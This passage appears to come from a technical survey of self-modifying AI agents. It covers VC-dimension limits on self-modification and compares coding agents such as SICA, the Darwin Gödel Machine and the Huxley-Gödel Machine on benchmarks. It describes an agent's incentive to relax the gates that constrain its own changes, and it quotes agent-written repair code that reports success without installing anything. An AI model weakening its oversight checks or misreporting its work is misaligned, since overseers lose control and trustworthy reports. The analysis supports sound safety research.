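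Wu and colleagues prove that such a gate eventually stops accepting changes if each test has a fixed maximum number of win-or-lose observations. Under this limit, a test's chance of accepting a good change is at most a fixed multiple of its chance of accepting a worthless one. The chances of accepting worthless changes add up to no more than the budget, so the expected number of acceptances is finite. For 512 observations, however, the multiple is so large that the proof gives no useful estimate of when the gate will stop accepting changes.

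The success-story algorithm does not run out in this way, because it can undo its mistakes. It also measures what happens after later changes, while the statistical gate measures only a candidate's present gain over the current version. A system could measure repeatedly and also account for later changes by testing many descendants of each version, as some coding agents do.

### When better scores make learning harder

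A change can improve a system's score but make it harder for the system to learn from later data. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension. It arises when an agent keeps enlarging the range of predictors it can use.

A polynomial of degree 9 can pass through any ten points at different horizontal positions, even if their heights are random. An agent that has ten data points and keeps raising the polynomial's degree will eventually fit them perfectly, but the fit is no evidence that the curve will predict the next point.

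A standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples to which a family of predictors can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. If the VC dimension is at least as large as the agent's data set, some predictors may fit all the data by chance.

Wang and colleagues apply this measure to every predictor the agent could reach by modifying itself. Let $\mathcal{G}_{reach}(u)$ be the set of all these predictors for an agent with utility function $u$. The agent can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever process generates them, if and only if

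$$VC(\mathcal{G}_{reach}(u)) \leq K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

The first version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately. This is not enough, because an agent that can rewrite itself into any of infinitely many versions can fit any data by choosing the right one, even if each version contains just one fixed predictor and so has no flexibility. A later revision of the paper limits the VC dimension of the whole set of versions.

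Wang and colleagues' proof that a self-modifying agent would destroy its own ability to learn depends on three assumptions, so it doesn't apply to every such agent. They assume that the agent's utility function directly rewards flexibility, that the agent can always become more flexible without fitting its present data less well, and that it accepts any change that provably raises its utility immediately, without considering later learning. An agent that followed the global rule would count the lost learning against the change, provided it could foresee the loss.

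### A limit on flexibility

The proposed safeguard has two gates. One requires a clear improvement on validation data, which the agent has not used for training. The other requires the new version to stay within a family of predictors whose VC dimension is at most a fixed limit.

The required improvement in measured error is $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any predictor in the family, and $\tau$ is the smallest true improvement worth having. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the required improvement is 0.05. A fall in measured error from 0.20 to 0.15 meets this requirement. The old version's true error is then at least 0.18 and the new version's is at most 0.17, so the true improvement is at least 0.01.

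The agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of candidates without dividing an error budget, because $\varepsilon$ covers every predictor in the family at once. This works only if the family and the thresholds are fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. The agent can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 0.20 and the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.05, at most 15 changes can each improve it by 0.01.

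In a simulation, an agent with both gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without this safeguard kept changing, and their errors on new data increased.

The safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that can rewrite the gates may benefit immediately from relaxing them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit. They do not claim to have fully solved this problem.

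Finding a useful limit is difficult too. Programs that must fit in a fixed amount of memory always meet the theorem's condition, because there are only finitely many of them. Programs of at most $l$ bits have a VC dimension of at most $l$. For one-megabyte programs this limit is 8 million, so a guarantee based on it would need many millions of examples. A much lower limit might exclude useful changes, since modern neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory gives no useful guarantee.

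Wang and colleagues expect a similar problem in coding agents that keep adding tools, memory or new ways of checking their work. Each edit may help the agent pass a visible set of tests, but the range of programs the agent could become grows faster than the evidence from those tests.

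## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The agent's own tools and instructions are also files, so it can edit them like any other software. Since 2025, researchers have built several agents that repeatedly modify themselves. These systems differ mainly in how they choose which version to modify next.

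### What the agents change

The agent usually edits only its scaffolding and leaves the language model fixed. The scaffolding consists of the prompts, the tools and the control code, which determines, for example, when to run tests and how often to retry. *SIA* (2026) is an exception because it also updates the model's parameters.

Most agents write a new version between rounds of testing, but some change while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its tools during a software task.

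The edits are often ordinary programming improvements. In one system, the first version could only view or replace whole files. Later versions could view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and chose the best one with another language model call.

### Promoting the best scorer

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) use a rule close to the greedy one. Their system, SICA, tests each new version and stores the result. The version with the highest score so far then reads the stored results, chooses an improvement and edits its own code to produce the next version.

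The score combines success with speed and cost:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. Saving a dollar per problem counts as much as solving another 5% of the problems. An agent that runs out of time on a problem gets half the value the formula gives.

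Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a cost of about $7,000. One of their tests used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent solved 17% of the 50 at the start, 53% in round 14, and 51% in the last round.

The score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53%. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes. Chance could not plausibly explain the whole rise from 17% to 53%, although choosing the best of 16 versions somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

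SICA improved little on mathematics and science questions that its model could already answer. The reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets, while the whole agent started with an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps in the agent's code interrupted the model's own reasoning.

SICA stores every version, so a bad edit does not destroy a good program. But SICA never builds directly on a version that scores below the best. If it made change C alone, it would return to the earlier version before it could add D. It could still find the combination by making both changes in one edit, or by reading about C in the stored results and trying it again with D.

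### Keeping an archive of weaker versions

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. The DGM keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and lets weaker versions have descendants too.

Each round has these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random. The chance is roughly proportional to the parent's score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. No version's chance is ever zero.
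2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two then attempts another 140.

The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks.

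Zhang and colleagues also tested agents running o3-mini on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the first agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the smaller set was probably no easier, and the best agent had either partly adapted to the 50 tasks or been lucky on them.

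The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions, in rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. Later versions built on each of them beat every earlier agent. A system that always modified the top scorer would not have continued from either one. However, a score on 60 tasks can easily be 6 points too low by chance, so these dips do not prove that the two versions were worse than their parents.

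### How much the archive helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. The table shows the best scores, with the first agent for comparison.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

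The last row is the experiment without open-ended exploration, which removes the archive. It shows that a system needs some way to recover from a bad edit. The system in this experiment continues from its latest version even when an earlier one scored higher, so the experiment does not test the greedy rule.

The system in the third row tests the greedy rule, since it has an archive but always chooses the top scorer. It scores about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. This is the best evidence in the paper that sometimes choosing weaker versions helps.

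The size of that benefit is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report the spread between runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version scored well below that range, but its results may vary more between runs, because an early lucky score can determine the whole search.

Improved agents seem to be better editors as well as better problem solvers. About 51% of the new versions in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the row where the first agent made every edit. This supports the DGM's main assumption, that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself.

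Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% on 200 tasks, while the first agent scored 19.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best Polyglot agent scored 33.3% and the first agent 32.0%, a difference of only about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as a sign of generality too, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

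### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM gives weaker agents a chance without estimating which of them have the most potential. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, try to make that estimate in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), first released in October 2025.

They call an agent's ability to produce good descendants its metaproductivity. They call the gap between this ability and the agent's own score the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

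Their measure uses the clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the system picks its final agent by true utility, the clade metaproductivity of agent $a$ is

$$CMP_{\pi}(\mathcal{T}, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\, a)} U(a')\right]$$

- $\mathcal{T}$ is the present tree of agents, and $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out.
- $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that final tree, including $a$ itself.
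- $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves.
- $\pi$ is the procedure that decides which agents to modify and test.

It is the expected score of the best agent in $a$'s lineage at the end of the search. This is a kind of value-to-go in which only the final result counts.

The system cannot observe the future tree, so it uses the test results it already has:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

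Suppose agent X passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 5. Agent Y passes only 5, but its children pass 7 and 6. X scores higher than Y, but Y's clade (Y and its children) passes 18 of 30 tests, while X's passes 15. Like the success-story algorithm, this method counts later results when it scores a change.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, uses these estimates to choose the next parent through a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The range is wider for clades with few tests, so their agents still have a chance of being chosen, and it narrows as the budget runs out.

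SICA tests every new agent on the whole task set, while the DGM tests new agents in batches. The HGM assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well themselves, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

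The estimate averages over existing agents, whereas the definition concerns the best future descendant. A clade with one excellent descendant and many poor ones would therefore have a high true value but a low average. Testing the better agents more often reduces this problem, because their results then carry more weight in the average.

A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is its own score. The method cannot identify a promising but low-scoring agent until that agent has had children, which happens only if a lucky draw selects it.

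### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true clade values could do what a Gödel machine would do. The theorem has several assumptions:

- Only the utility of the final agent counts, with no reward along the way.
- An agent's expected result on a task is the same whenever the test takes place.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
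- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and the prover knows the utility function.

In this setting, the Gödel machine chooses only between its current program, called the parent, and one new child, and it can never return to an earlier agent. Every agent it can reach after a choice therefore belongs to the chosen agent's clade. This makes the clade value equal to the value-to-go in the Bellman equation, so choosing the agent with the higher clade value is optimal. In a tie, the machine keeps the parent.

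The assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem accounts for the time a machine spends searching for a proof and the reward it loses meanwhile, but the assumptions here set both to zero. The proof is also about true clade values and does not show that pooled test results approximate them.

The HGM also differs from the machine in the theorem because it can return to any agent in its tree. This can make a high clade value misleading. If an agent already has a descendant that solves 60% of tasks, its clade value is at least 60%, even if every further child it produces is useless. The value of the next edit depends on how much it would raise the best score in the whole tree. Wang and colleagues define a broader measure, global metaproductivity, that covers the whole tree, but they consider it hard to estimate.

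### How well the estimate predicts

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and the HGM. For each agent in the finished trees, they found the highest score among its descendants. They then calculated how strongly these scores correlated with each system's own estimates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The weighted correlation gives more influence to agents whose estimates rest on more tests.

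| System and estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM, clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate did better in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench was small without the weights. Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself. The remaining branches still predicted the best one fairly well.

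Wang and colleagues calculated agents' own scores and clade estimates on different trees, and so for different sets of agents, which weakens the comparison. Some of the trees were also small. SICA broke down on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its prompts became too long for the model. At 60 tests per agent, its correlation on that benchmark is based on only about six agents.

Calculating the clade estimate after the search also makes prediction easier. An agent needs at least two children before anything is left to predict from, and by then the system has already built on it. The figures therefore do not show how well HGM could pick out promising agents early.

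### Scores and computing time

All three systems started with the same agent and could use up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder divided the work the same way. Time is given in CPU-hours, the sum of the hours for which each processor was allocated.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
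|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the HGM's agent solved 34 tasks and the DGM's solved 32. A two-task lead could easily be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. It is encouraging that the HGM came first on both benchmarks, but two small leads are weak evidence that its selection rule is better.

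The time savings are much larger, but they provide little evidence about the clade measure. Both systems had the same limit on tests. HGM saved time by creating some agents while it tested others, instead of waiting for each batch to finish, and a system that selected parents by their own scores could do the same.

In a longer experiment, the HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and raised its agent's score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. On the 207 problems not in SWE-bench Verified, it scored 40.1%, solving 11 more problems than its starting version, which scored 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model, one problem fewer than the HGM's agent. The paper's claim of human-level design therefore means roughly equal performance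 on this benchmark.

Benchmark scores can miss useless edits. Wang and colleagues print part of an agent's code that is supposed to diagnose and repair errors. When a software module is missing, the code records that it "would attempt" to install the module and reports success without installing anything. Such code can stay in a lineage indefinitely if it does not lower the score, and later versions have to work around it.

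SWE-bench Verified also has faults. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had filtered out unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, however, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

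Faulty tests affect every agent that attempts the same problems, so large improvements such as the DGM's are probably real. But faulty tests make small differences even harder to interpret. If one agent leads another by two tasks, a few faulty tests could determine which ranks higher.

### Potential for improvement or less noise

Pooling the results of a clade might help identify agents that produce better descendants than their own scores suggest. Or it might only make the estimates of those scores more accurate, because relatives share most of their code and pooling bases each estimate on more tests.

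Better measurement alone could produce correlations like those in the paper. Suppose children are exactly as good as their parents, so no agent has any hidden potential. Let the true success rates of different lines of descent vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points. With 800 tests and 55 agents, each agent takes an average of about 14 tests. Its own score then has a standard error of about 13 points and a correlation of about 0.46 with its true success rate.

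Pooling the tests of ten relatives cuts the standard error to about 4 points and raises the correlation to about 0.86. The pooled estimate therefore predicts how good the descendants are much better, even though the lines differ only in the ability that the score is meant to measure.

SICA's results are only weak evidence against this explanation. SICA gives each agent 60 tests, which in the same example would give a correlation of about 0.73, higher than the reported 0.44 and 0.27. But the reported figures come from very few agents. SICA also lets only top scorers have children, so the agents being compared have similar scores, which tends to lower the correlation.

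A direct test would choose parents by their own scores and keep everything else in the HGM the same. Wang and colleagues do not report this experiment. A second version could give the candidate parents extra tests until their scores were as precise as the clade estimates. If the clade rule still found better agents, its advantage could not come entirely from more precise measurement.

Woods and colleagues' repeated runs with bacteria suggest a way to test coding agents for hidden potential. Researchers could start ten searches from each of two agents whose scores are equal and well measured. If one agent's descendants were consistently better, that agent would have potential that its score did not show.

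The DGM experiments suggest that agents differ in how well they edit code and that building on weaker versions can help. These findings don't show that clade results can identify in advance which weaker versions are worth building on. Pooling results across a clade very probably reduces noise, but it is not yet known whether it does more than that.

### Learning more from each failure

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the MGM, that keeps the HGM's rules for choosing parents but gives the editing agent more evidence for deciding what to edit. In the HGM, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. The MGM can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

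Such comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure. If two failed tasks each depend on four parts of the program but share only one, a single fault that caused both failures must be in the shared part. If another agent succeeds at a task that the first agent failed, the differences between their attempts may help locate the fault.

Liu and colleagues compared the MGM with the DGM and the HGM in simulations where each had the same budget and every kind of edit used the same amount of it. An agent was a list of parts, each right or wrong, and it solved a task only if all the parts needed for that task were right. The MGM came closer to a perfect program than either of the others whenever comparisons made a correct repair more likely. The researchers chose how much more likely, so the simulations show the benefit better diagnosis would bring, but not how much real agents gain from it.

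In the simulations, an agent's prospects depend on how many of its parts are wrong, and its skill at editing never changes. If the HGM beat the DGM there, it would have to be because it used tests better rather than because it found agents with hidden potential.

On Polyglot, the MGM raised the score of an agent using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The resulting code scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gains are far larger than the HGM's, but the MGM also used newer models. The paper's chart of Polyglot scores mixes results from a 60-task subset and the full 225 tasks, so small differences in it mean little.

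Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system by Weng and colleagues, also shares information between branches. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes it as combining different branches of the tree by letting a group of agents take part in each improvement. If one branch has found change C and another has found D, such a system could combine them. A system that judges each branch separately would have to discover both in the same branch.

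### Comparing code before testing it

Fu and colleagues' own system, SIFT, reduces testing. A language model compares each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong existing agents and picks a winner in each comparison. The model is not given the benchmark tasks or results. SIFT combines these choices into a ranking, much as a chess rating combines the results of games.

The system chooses parent $i$ with probability

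$$P(i) \propto \exp\left(-\alpha\, r_b(i) - \beta\, r_a(i) - \eta \log(1 + v_i)\right)$$

- $r_b(i)$ is the agent's rank according to the language model's preferences, and $r_a(i)$ is its rank by test score. The best agent has the lowest number.
- $v_i$ is how often the agent has already been a parent.
- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how much each part matters.

Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. A new agent can therefore become a parent before its tests finish. Until they do, SIFT uses the test score of the new agent's parent.

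Fu and colleagues criticise the HGM for giving agents different random tasks, because an agent that gets easy tasks looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem: agents usually finish easy tasks sooner, so many had perfect results on their first ten tests before their scores dropped quickly. SIFT gives every agent the same 50 tasks. If such noise was common in the HGM's individual scores, averaging over relatives would help even if the agents did not differ in potential.

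With the smaller Qwen3-Coder model, SIFT reached 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 edits. The search used 224 CPU-hours and about $34 in fees. The HGM reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours. With o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1%, and three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. All four runs beat the DGM's 30.7%, although SIFT used a different model for the edits because the original was no longer available.

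Fu and colleagues estimate that the o3-mini run cost about $150. At that price, researchers could afford the experiment modelled on the bacteria, since ten searches from each of two equally good agents would cost about $3,000.

### Selecting changes without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the search. Schmidhuber and several other creators of the HGM also worked on this paper. In its system, ELITE, the current agent proposes several improvements and writes each one separately, starting from the same version of its code.

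Automatic checks discard any version that does not run or lacks a required part. A language model then reads the remaining versions and identifies which changes complement one another, which overlap and which conflict. It combines a compatible selection of these changes into one new program. The new program replaces the current agent only if it passes stricter checks.

Ren and colleagues compared the final agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark from SWE-bench Verified. The first agent solved 60.0%. ELITE raised this to 85.6%, the DGM to 86.7% and the HGM to 88.3%. ELITE's search took about a ninth of the DGM's time and a third of the HGM's.

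The HGM led the DGM by one task out of 60, and ELITE by fewer than two. This test did not show a large advantage for the clade measure over ordinary scores, but it may have been too easy to reveal one, since the DGM's agent left only eight tasks unsolved.

ELITE considers several changes together, so it directly handles changes whose effects depend on one another. It could accept C and D as a pair without ever running C alone, or detect that A stores data in a format that B cannot read. It does not estimate how a change will affect later searches, so it would reject a harmful edit to the search only if the language model flagged the problem or a check failed.

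When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's filter for broken versions, performance collapsed. Even with the filter, a change that runs correctly but makes the agent worse at its tasks can still pass, and ELITE has no test scores during the search to reveal the mistake.
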